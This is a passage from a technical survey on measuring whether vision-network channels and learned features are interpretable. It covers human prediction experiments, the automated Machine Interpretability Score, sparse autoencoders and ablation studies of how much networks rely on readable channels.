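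That calculation uses the exact value along each direction, whereas a person reads a detector as "on" or "off". Later layers can therefore use small differences in value that the detector's name doesn't explain, as they can with an SSB. The ReLU sets negative values to zero in each original channel separately, so the network treats its channels as separate units in at least one step, but it has no such step for the directions that a search finds.

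Redesigning a network has much in common with searching an ordinary one for readable directions. Each channel of an SSB or a USB starts as a weighted sum of channels in a frozen, ordinary network, so the bottleneck's directions already existed in that network. The bottleneck restricts the later layers to those directions. Designs that retrain the earlier layers, such as PIP-Net and QPM, can also create features that the ordinary network didn't have. A direct test would compare a USB with a learned rotation of the same layer, using the same concepts and the same search for thresholds. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas cite the USB as a relative of their method but did not make this comparison.

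## Testing whether people can read the features

Network Dissection and AUiC compare activation maps with annotated pictures and use a match with a named concept as a sign that people can read the channel. Researchers can also test readability by showing people what a channel responds to and asking them to predict its response to new pictures.

### Choosing between two pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the experiment that later studies adopted. A participant sees nine reference pictures that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it as little as possible. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range. The participant picks the one that seems to activate the channel more, and guessing gives the right answer half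 the time. For example, if the strongly activating pictures all contain wheels and the new photographs show a bicycle and a lake, the participant should pick the bicycle.

Borowski and colleagues tested ten people on channels from many layers of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% of the time with synthetic images generated to activate the channel as strongly as possible. In a control without references, accuracy was close to 50%, so participants could not succeed just by picking the more striking photograph.

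The advantage of photographs was a surprise because a synthetic image can in principle isolate a feature such as feathers, whereas a photograph that activates a channel for feathers probably also shows a beak and some sky. The new pictures were photographs too, which may have favoured photographic references, but Borowski and colleagues point out that people mostly want to predict how a network handles natural pictures. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, at 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels that researchers had picked for their clarity were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

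The 92% is close to an upper limit, because Borowski and colleagues deliberately took the new pictures from the extremes of activation. A participant can also succeed without finding one meaning that fits all the strongly activating pictures. Suppose five of them show wheels and four show shop signs. A new picture of a wheel matches five of them, so the choice is easy even though the channel is polysemantic. The experiment measures how well people can predict a channel, which is a weaker property than matching a single concept, as measured by AUiC.

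### Nine networks compared

A larger network has more channels, so they might not need to share features. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the experiment on seven convolutional networks and two vision transformers to test whether larger networks have channels that are easier to read. The smallest network, GoogLeNet, has 6.8 million weights, and the largest, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million. Some of the networks were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

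Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant completed practice trials, 40 real trials, and five obvious trials meant to catch people who weren't paying attention. They collected 133,310 trials and kept the 76,000 that passed all their checks, which came from about 1,900 people. The published dataset covers 767 units.

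With photographs as references, people's accuracy was around 80% for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. None of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and both ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did worse. Synthetic references were less helpful for every network tested with them. With these references, a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial changes to its input was significantly easier to read than all the others except GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, the readability of a network's units had no visible relation to its ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from about 60% to 85% across the networks.

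Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder for two ResNet-50s by replacing the most extreme new pictures with ones at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which are still very strong. Accuracy dropped steeply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. A unit that was easy in the first version was not necessarily easy in the second. This agrees with the low stability scores that Losch and colleagues found for ordinary channels. People who have seen the pictures that activate a channel most strongly may therefore know little about the rest of what it does.

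### Rarely active units were not easier

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether rarely active units are easier to read, since such a unit might respond to something specific that people could recognise. For each unit, they computed the average share of zero or negative values in its activation maps across the ImageNet validation images, and the share of those images for which the whole map had no positive value. Neither measure was meaningfully related to how well people predicted the unit's responses.

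Noise in the human scores probably doesn't explain this, because an automated measure described below predicts the same scores well. But the result concerns only across-image sparsity, because both sparsity measures describe one channel at a time. The made-up layers B and C in the first section would look equally sparse by these measures, although only C is sparse across channels.

The networks were also ordinary ones that weren't trained to be sparse, so the finding isn't a test of a USB or any other layer in which channels compete. It is evidence against the idea that rare activity is enough to make a channel readable, which is one reason sometimes given for preferring sparse layers.

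### Finding the answer by elimination

Participants may also choose correctly without understanding what activates a channel. For example, if the weakly activating references show corn and so does one of the new pictures, participants can pick the other picture by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They repeated the experiment on two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with pictures from the middle of the channel's activation range, which carry almost no information about what activates it.

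Accuracy should then have been 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32. Borowski and colleagues' control could not have revealed this problem because it also removed the weakly activating references.

In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's new baseline, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, and conclude that the ranking reverses. But ResNet-50's higher baseline left it less room to improve. As a share of the distance between the baseline and 100%, the gains are nearly equal, at 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32. The experiment shows that people do learn something about both networks, but it can't determine which is easier to read.

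### A program in place of participants

GoogLeNet alone has about seven thousand units, and testing them all with people would cost around $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel therefore replaced the participants with a program that computes a Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). The program solves the same task, using DreamSim to compare the pictures. DreamSim is a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two pictures look.

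First, the program computes the average similarity f between a new picture q and each set of nine references:

s(q, E) = average of f(q, e) over the pictures e in E

It then subtracts the similarity to the weakly activating set, E₋, from the similarity to the strongly activating set, E₊:

Δ(q) = s(q, E₊) − s(q, E₋)

The strongly activating new picture, q₊, should have a higher Δ than the weakly activating one, q₋. A sigmoid turns the gap between them into a probability of choosing correctly:

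p = σ( (Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)) / α )

A unit's MIS is the average of p over its 20 tasks. Zimmermann and colleagues set α to 0.16 by fitting it to human scores for 5% of the units in the 2023 dataset. The formula here divides by α because multiplying by 0.16 could not produce the scores near 1 that they report.

The table gives made-up similarities for a channel that responds to wheels.

| New picture | Similarity to strong set | Similarity to weak set | Δ |
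|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Weakly activating | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

The gap is 0.40, and σ(0.40/0.16) is 0.92. Now suppose that four of the nine strongly activating references show shop signs, and that a picture of a wheel has a similarity of only 0.30 to those four. The strongly activating picture's average similarity to the set falls to 0.47, and p falls to 0.84, which is still high despite the second meaning. Elimination can also raise p. If the strongly activating picture is equally similar to both sets, the weakly activating picture alone brings p to 0.65.

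Despite these weaknesses, the MIS predicts human results in this task well. Its correlation with human scores was 0.98 across the networks in the 2023 study and 0.80 across single units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that noise in the 30 human answers per unit limits the correlation across units to 0.82. When two older similarity models replaced DreamSim, the correlations across units were 0.50 and 0.70.

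They also tested the MIS on units that nobody had judged before. From GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then ran the experiment with 236 new participants. As predicted, people did best on the units with high scores, worst on those with low scores, and in between on random ones. The correlation between their performance and the MIS was 0.85. This is convincing evidence that the program can replace human participants in this task, though any flaws in the task would remain.

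### Readability across models, layers and training

Zimmermann and colleagues used the MIS to compare more than 70 million units from 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. The models differed mainly in their worst units, since the best units of nearly all models scored around 0.95. In models with especially varied units, a separate group of units scored only slightly above 0.5, meaning the pictures that activated each of these units most strongly had little in common.

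More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The 2023 study found no such relation when it used photographs as references, but it compared only nine models.

Within a model, the average score usually fell over the first fifth of the layers, then rose steadily and dropped again in the last tenth. Wider layers tended to score higher, though the trend was weak for batch normalisation and clear only for convolutional and linear layers. This fits the idea that channels share features when a layer has too few channels, and it agrees with the extra detectors that Bau and colleagues found after widening AlexNet. The trend may not count against narrow bottlenecks such as an SSB or a USB, because they require channels to stay separate and ordinary training does not. Width may also correlate with other properties, such as depth.

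Zimmermann and colleagues tracked the MIS while training a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, or passes through the training pictures. Even before training, the network's average score was above 0.5, because many of its random units responded to colour. The score jumped to about 0.93 after one epoch, then declined while accuracy kept rising. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise. If so, a high MIS can mean that a channel detects something simple, and a designer who maximised the MIS might end up with a layer of colour detectors. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that networks optimised for such a score could do well on it and still be hard to understand.

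### What happened when sparsity varied

The MIS can score directions as well as channels, so Zimmermann and colleagues used it to test sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's values as a longer list of features with only a few active at once. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the autoencoder features scored about the same as the original channels, which already averaged 0.912. In a less readable layer of a ResNet-50, the channels averaged 0.854. The table shows the scores of autoencoders with ten times as many features as that layer has channels, trained with increasing penalties on activity.

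| Features active at once | Average MIS |
|---|---|
| 233 | 0.892 |
| 138 | 0.908 |
| 99 | 0.916 |
| 75 | 0.915 |
| 60 | 0.919 |
| 49 | 0.918 |
| 41 | 0.922 |
| 35 | 0.918 |

The score rose as the features became sparser, but nearly all of the rise came before the number of active features fell below 100. The densest autoencoder scored 0.038 above the original channels, and making the features sparser added at most another 0.030. More than half of the largest gain over the original channels therefore came from replacing them with a longer list of moderately sparse features.

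This experiment comes closer to testing across-channel sparsity than the 2023 analysis, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that sparsity. When the total number of features stays the same and fewer are active at once, the average feature must also be active less often, so the experiment can't show which change raised the score. People also did not judge the autoencoder features, and Zimmermann and colleagues had validated the MIS only on ordinary units.

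Directions had also scored higher than single channels on an earlier automated index. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, scored a direction by how similar its five most activating pictures are to each other. They checked their similarity model against the 2023 human data, and it matched them reasonably well in the early layers of a ResNet-50 but not in later ones, so they used only an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small pictures. Directions found by clustering also scored higher there than the features of a small sparse autoencoder. The advantage was largest when they measured similarity by average colour alone, so the directions may partly be better colour detectors.

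In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used human participants to compare channels with learned directions in convolutional networks. In their 2026 paper, they summarise one of the results as a warning that testing only single channels can hide real differences in how readable networks' features are, because superposition affects some networks more than others.

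### Pointing at a feature and describing it

In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two pictures with two tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. They tested six vision transformers, which are not convolutional networks. Two had learned to classify ImageNet pictures from human labels. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of pictures and serve as a starting point for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from pictures alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from pictures with captions.

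The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each model's image encoder and tested its features rather than the layer's own channels. For each of 559 pictures of different kinds of things, they selected the three features that contributed most to the model's prediction. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs and heat maps showing where the feature was active in those photographs.

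In the localizability task, participants then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on p, the share of the picture's pixels with a lower heat-map value than the clicked one, and on m, the same share for a pixel with the average value:

score = 0.5 · p/m if p < m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

Suppose 70% of the pixels have below-average values, and a participant clicks on a pixel with a higher value than 91% of all pixels. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.3 = 0.85. A score of 0.5 corresponds to clicking on a pixel of average value. Colin and colleagues call this chance level, but random clicks in this example would average 0.40. People also don't click at random. Most would probably choose the main object in the photograph, where many features are active. Measuring how much this habit contributes to the scores would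 require clicks from people who had not seen the feature's explanation.

In the semanticity task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between the description and the parts of the nine photographs where the feature was most active. This similarity averages 0.19 for unrelated descriptions and pictures. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

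The study recruited about 440 people and analysed 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed its checks. The table gives the results, with localizability multiplied by 100.

| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
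| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of these scores. They were most confident about DINOv2, which ranked last on two of the measures and second to last on the third.

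The size of the gap depends partly on the heat maps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heat maps from a different method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and both DINOv3 and CLIP overtook ViT-S. The low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP depended less on the choice of heat map.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and performance on other tasks, and concluded that readability and capability are largely independent. But with only six models, they could have missed a fairly strong correlation. The correlations with classification and segmentation accuracy were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, which is compatible with the moderate negative correlation found using the MIS across 835 models.

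The best predictor of readability was locality, the degree to which a feature's heat map is concentrated in a small area. Across the six models, locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability and 0.99 with plausibility. It is a fourth kind of sparsity, which concerns where a feature is active within a picture rather than how many channels are active or how often. This result gives some support to designs that reward compact responses, such as the templates of Zhang and colleagues. However, the 2023 study found that a related measure, the local contrast of a unit's activation maps, did not predict how readable single units in convolutional networks were. The two studies used different measures, tasks and networks, so either result may not hold for interpretable convolutional networks.

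### Human scores and concept matching

The two studies by Zimmermann and colleagues and the 2026 study of vision transformers do not compare their results numerically with the number of unique detectors or with AUiC. In their human check of Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues tested whether its labels fitted, but not whether networks with more detectors were easier to read.

The available rankings don't agree well. Zhou and colleagues counted more unique detectors in ResNet and DenseNet than in GoogLeNet. But in the 2023 human experiment, neither ResNet-50 nor DenseNet-201 was easier to read than GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet also had the highest MIS of all 835 models. The comparison is loose, because the networks differ in version and training, and because the human experiment sampled many layers while the highest counts come from late ones. Still, some disagreement is expected, because unreadable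 channels lower the average score of randomly chosen units but not a count of unique detectors. AUiC is also an average over channels, so in this respect it should behave more like the human scores.

For single channels, AUiC and the task of choosing between two pictures can disagree in either direction. A channel that responds clearly to a concept nobody annotated adds little to AUiC, though people could easily match a new picture to its reference pictures. A channel that is active on the road beside cars would overlap poorly with the label "car", but people could choose correctly by looking for cars, since the experiment uses the channel's average over the whole picture. Localizability is closer to what AUiC measures, because it depends on where the feature is active. Colin and colleagues object more broadly to Network Dissection, arguing that matching human concepts is not the same as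 being interpretable.

These studies did not use the choice between two pictures or the clicking task to test any of the interpretable designs in the preceding sections, including the SSBs and USBs, the filters trained for one part or one class, PIP-Net and QPM. The closest cases they tested are ordinary networks that those designs start from, such as ResNet-50, and autoencoder features from GoogLeNet. The autoencoder features were scored only by the program, not by people.

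A useful first test would be to compute each channel's contribution to AUiC in an SSB, a USB and the original layer, and check whether that contribution predicts human scores. The MIS would be the fastest substitute for participants, taking less than an hour to compute for an average network, but it suits street scenes badly because it compares whole pictures. Most street photographs contain roads, buildings and cars, so the strongly and weakly activating sets for a wheel channel might look much the same. Asking people to click where they expect the channel to be active would avoid this problem.

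## Whether readable channels are the ones the network uses

Unique detectors, AUiC and the experiments with human participants all describe when a channel is active. They don't measure what later layers do with that activity, so a channel could match "wheel" perfectly even if the network's output doesn't depend on it. To find out whether a network uses a channel, researchers have to intervene, usually by ablating the channel. They fix it at zero (or another constant) for every picture and measure how the output changes.

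Editing an image tests what activates a channel, but not what the channel does to the output. *LINE* (2026) describes an experiment that used an image generator to remove a volcano or a steam train from photographs, after which the activations of the ResNet-50 channels with those labels fell to nearly zero. Such edits can still correct a label. According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, one feature that seemed to detect open mouths also needed eyes and a nose, so the region where a feature is active may not contain everything that activates it.

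### A perfect channel with no effect

Suppose channels A and B are both 1 on every wheel pixel and 0 elsewhere. Each has an IoU of 1 with "wheel" and contributes the maximum of 1 to AUiC. The next layer computes

n = max(0, 1 − A − B)

and the network reports a wheel wherever n is 0.

| Channels set to zero | n on a wheel | n elsewhere | Wheels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | All |
| A | 0 | 1 | All |
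| B | 0 | 1 | All |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | None |

Removing either channel alone changes nothing at any location. Someone who tested the channels one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither, even though it needs at least one of them to detect wheels.

Trained networks also have such backups. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing two units together harmed classification more than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an idealised model, in which the fact that ablating a component has no effect is not enough to show that it is unimportant.

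An ablation can also exaggerate a channel's importance. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that setting a component to zero may disturb a network in ways that never happen in normal use. One alternative is to replace zero with the constant that does the least damage.

### Class-selective channels and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether networks depend more on channels that respond mainly to one class. They measured this preference with

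selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the channel's average activation for its strongest class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. The index is 1 if only one class activates the channel and 0 if all classes activate it equally.

A readable channel can have modest selectivity. Suppose four of ten classes have wheels, and a channel that detects wheels perfectly averages 4 on each of those classes and 0 on the rest. Then μ_max is 4, μ_rest is 12/9, or about 1.33, and the selectivity is only 0.5.

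Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They set each unit to zero because fixing channels at their average did more damage in the CIFAR-10 network. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity correlated only weakly (0.095) with the rise in test loss when it was removed. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective channels did less harm, but nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. In later layers, selectivity and importance were unrelated. In the ResNet-50, too, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing others.

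Weak effects of single channels may even be a sign that a network generalises well. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 and removed growing numbers of channels from each. The five networks that did best on new pictures withstood this better than the five that did worst. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels were especially sensitive to losing channels.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading. They added that they had tested selectivity for classes, not for features such as wheels, so their result doesn't settle whether networks use the channels that raise AUiC.

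### Losing one class out of 365

Overall accuracy can hide a large effect on a few classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took an AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene and removed a channel that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss on one class lowers the average over 365 classes by 0.06 points.

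For more than half of the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes, the largest drop will look big partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the same layer. This reduced accuracy on the worst-affected classes less than removing the original channels did.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a channel's class selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy. But removing a more selective channel tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the worst-affected class. Removing a channel with a high IoU for a named concept tended to do the same, although that relation was weaker, probably because a channel that detects beds or trees helps with many classes.

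They also tried to predict which class would suffer most from a channel's removal, using only the channel's IoU with each concept. A simple classifier trained on channels from three AlexNets predicted the right class, out of 365, for 38.7% of the channels in two others. This is strong evidence that a channel's match with named concepts is related to how the network uses it.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of channels from a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes. They first removed each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer separately and ranked them by how much this reduced accuracy on one class. They ranked the channels on training pictures and tested the group removals on held-out ones. The four most important channels for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

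| Channels removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The other classes gave similar results. Removing a class's 20 most important channels lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

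Bau and colleagues chose the 20 channels for the damage their removal caused, so the table doesn't show that the network relies more on readable channels. A more relevant result is that, in this network, channels that ranked among the top four for many classes had a higher IoU with their concept, Network Dissection's measure of readability, than channels that mattered for one class or none.

These findings are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, because a channel can be dispensable on average and still matter a great deal for recognizing youth hostels, and a group of channels can be necessary even when each member has a substitute. More recently, *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reported that suppressing the 10% most face-selective units in a vision encoder impaired the recognition of faces.

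### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows whether a finished network depends on a channel, but not whether the network could have learned the task without such channels. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding the selectivity index to the training loss:

Loss = CE − α · (average selectivity)

CE is the cross-entropy loss. Training reduces selectivity when α is negative and increases it when α is positive. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

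Without the extra term, a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the ordinary level.

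Even the smallest increase in selectivity that Leavitt and Morcos tried lowered accuracy, which dropped to about 25% for the ResNet-18 at α = 5. They conclude that class selectivity in single channels is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

Training might only have moved selectivity from single channels into combinations of channels, as a rotation would. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sums of channels with the highest selectivity. In most layers these sums also became less selective, so training had reduced selectivity there and not just moved it. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. Close to the output, class information seems to remain available in combinations of channels even when it isn't apparent in single ones.

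The harm from extra selectivity is a concern for position templates and class-specific gates, because both tie channels to classes. However, the gated ResNet-20 described earlier gained slightly in accuracy on CIFAR-10, possibly because its gates act only on the last convolutional layer. Even so, Leavitt and Morcos found similar harm when they limited their term to the last three layers.

The experiment is weaker evidence against readable channels in general. A wheel channel shared by cars, buses and bicycles is readable but has low class selectivity, so a network could satisfy a penalty on selectivity by learning more such channels. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs, so some selective channels in a finished network could be left over from that stage.

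### Activity and contribution

Ablating every channel and group would take too long in a large network. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, instead estimate each channel's contribution to the network's strongest output score. The simplest estimate multiplies the channel's activation by the slope of the score with respect to that activation. A very active channel can therefore contribute nothing, or contribute negatively because it lowers the score.

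This simple estimate would fail for duplicate channels. In the example, when A and B are both 1, a small change to either has no effect on n, so both slopes are zero. Melander and colleagues mainly used Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes along a path from a baseline to the actual values. If A and B rise together from 0 to 1, n falls from 1 to 0 over the first half of the path and then stays at 0. The method credits each channel with half of the change, although removing either one alone would have no effect.

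In a ResNet-50, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations at every layer examined. Melander and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of channels that act together, and a second one on the activations for comparison. For each ImageNet class, they took the group most correlated with it and removed its most heavily weighted channels. They could eliminate the class by removing fewer channels when the groups were based on contributions. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that spider and left other classes largely unaffected.

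Some of this advantage is unsurprising, because a method that measures effects on the output should find better targets for ablation. The advantage still shows that the channels most active on a class are not always those the network uses to recognise it. Melander and colleagues illustrate some groups with pictures of shiny wood and hands, which help identify violins, but such examples can't establish how readable the contributing channels usually are.

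*Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025), a master's thesis from Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Harvard, compares selectivity, causal effect and human recognition for the same channels. Bocini chose ten highly selective channels from the last convolutional block of a CLIP image encoder. He set each channel to zero, then to twice its original value, and measured how far the encoder's output vector moved relative to its length. The causal score is 1 − exp(−s), where s is the average relative shift. The table shows five of the ten channels.

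| Concept | Selectivity | Causal score | Human recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.440 |
| Donald Trump | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0.613 |
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.871 |
| Sailboat | 1.000 | 0.136 | 0.834 |
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.084 | 0.776 |

Selectivity here measures how well a channel separates pictures of the concept from other pictures. Human recognition is the share of strongly activating images, including synthetic ones, in which people recognised the concept. The lowest and highest causal scores correspond to average shifts of about 9% and 37%, so channels with nearly the same selectivity can differ about fourfold in their effect.

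Bocini found a correlation of −0.20 between the causal score and human recognition across all ten channels. With so few channels, the true relation could be moderately positive or negative. All ten were highly selective, so the thesis can't show whether less selective channels have weaker effects. Also, a shift in CLIP's output vector doesn't necessarily change how a picture is classified.

### Removing channels from a bottleneck

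The later layers of an SSB or a USB receive only the bottleneck's output, so the network's answer must depend on the channels as a set. In an ordinary network, the answer may not depend on the readable channels. Even in an SSB or a USB, some individual channels may not matter. An SSB has separate wheel channels for six kinds of vehicle, and some of them may replace each other as A and B do. Two groups of a USB could likewise each contain a channel for cars.

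The ablations described earlier, of the stage 4 SSB's building channels and the gated network's plane channels, are evidence that the networks use these readable channels as groups. Both experiments removed related channels together, so they can't show how much any single channel matters.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model layer designed to have readable units, one of which distinguishes grammatical words such as "the" from words with content. Removing that unit's output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, which is negligible. The paper attributes this to many units carrying the same feature and recommends removing the feature's direction from the whole layer instead. If the same happens in a convolutional bottleneck, a readable channel would reliably indicate that the network is using a concept, even though the network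 would not need that channel.

In PIP-Net and QPM, a class's score is a sum of contributions from its features, so a reader can calculate the effect of removing a feature without running an experiment. In the earlier example of the cardinal, the crest adds equally to the scores for "cardinal" and "blue jay", so removing it would leave the cardinal's lead unchanged at 2.4. Removing the red wing would leave the two classes tied.

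In an SSB or a USB, later layers combine the channels in more complicated ways, so researchers have to run the ablation. Zero is a poor replacement value for both designs. An SSB channel can be negative, so zero may be fairly strong evidence for its concept. The channel's average value at locations without the concept would be better. In a USB, exactly one channel per group is always active. Setting that channel to zero produces an input that the later layers did not receive in training, which might itself cause some of the damage. Activating the runner-up channel instead would avoid this problem.

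Such a test also needs controls. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a study of transformer components, recommends comparing the effect of ablating a component with the effects of ablating similar ones, and measuring it on data not used to select the component. For a wheel channel, a suitable comparison would be other channels from the same bottleneck that are active about as often.

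Even with such controls, damage from an ablation doesn't confirm what a channel means. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), removing twelve neurons from a language model harmed its answers far more than removing random neurons did. But replacing the twelve neurons' values with their values from other questions had almost no effect, so the neurons were important but carried nothing specific to the question.

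The same kind of replacement could test an SSB for leakage. If the car-wheel channel indicates only that a car's wheel is present, swapping its values between a sports car's wheel and a family car's wheel should leave the segmentation unchanged. A change would suggest leakage.
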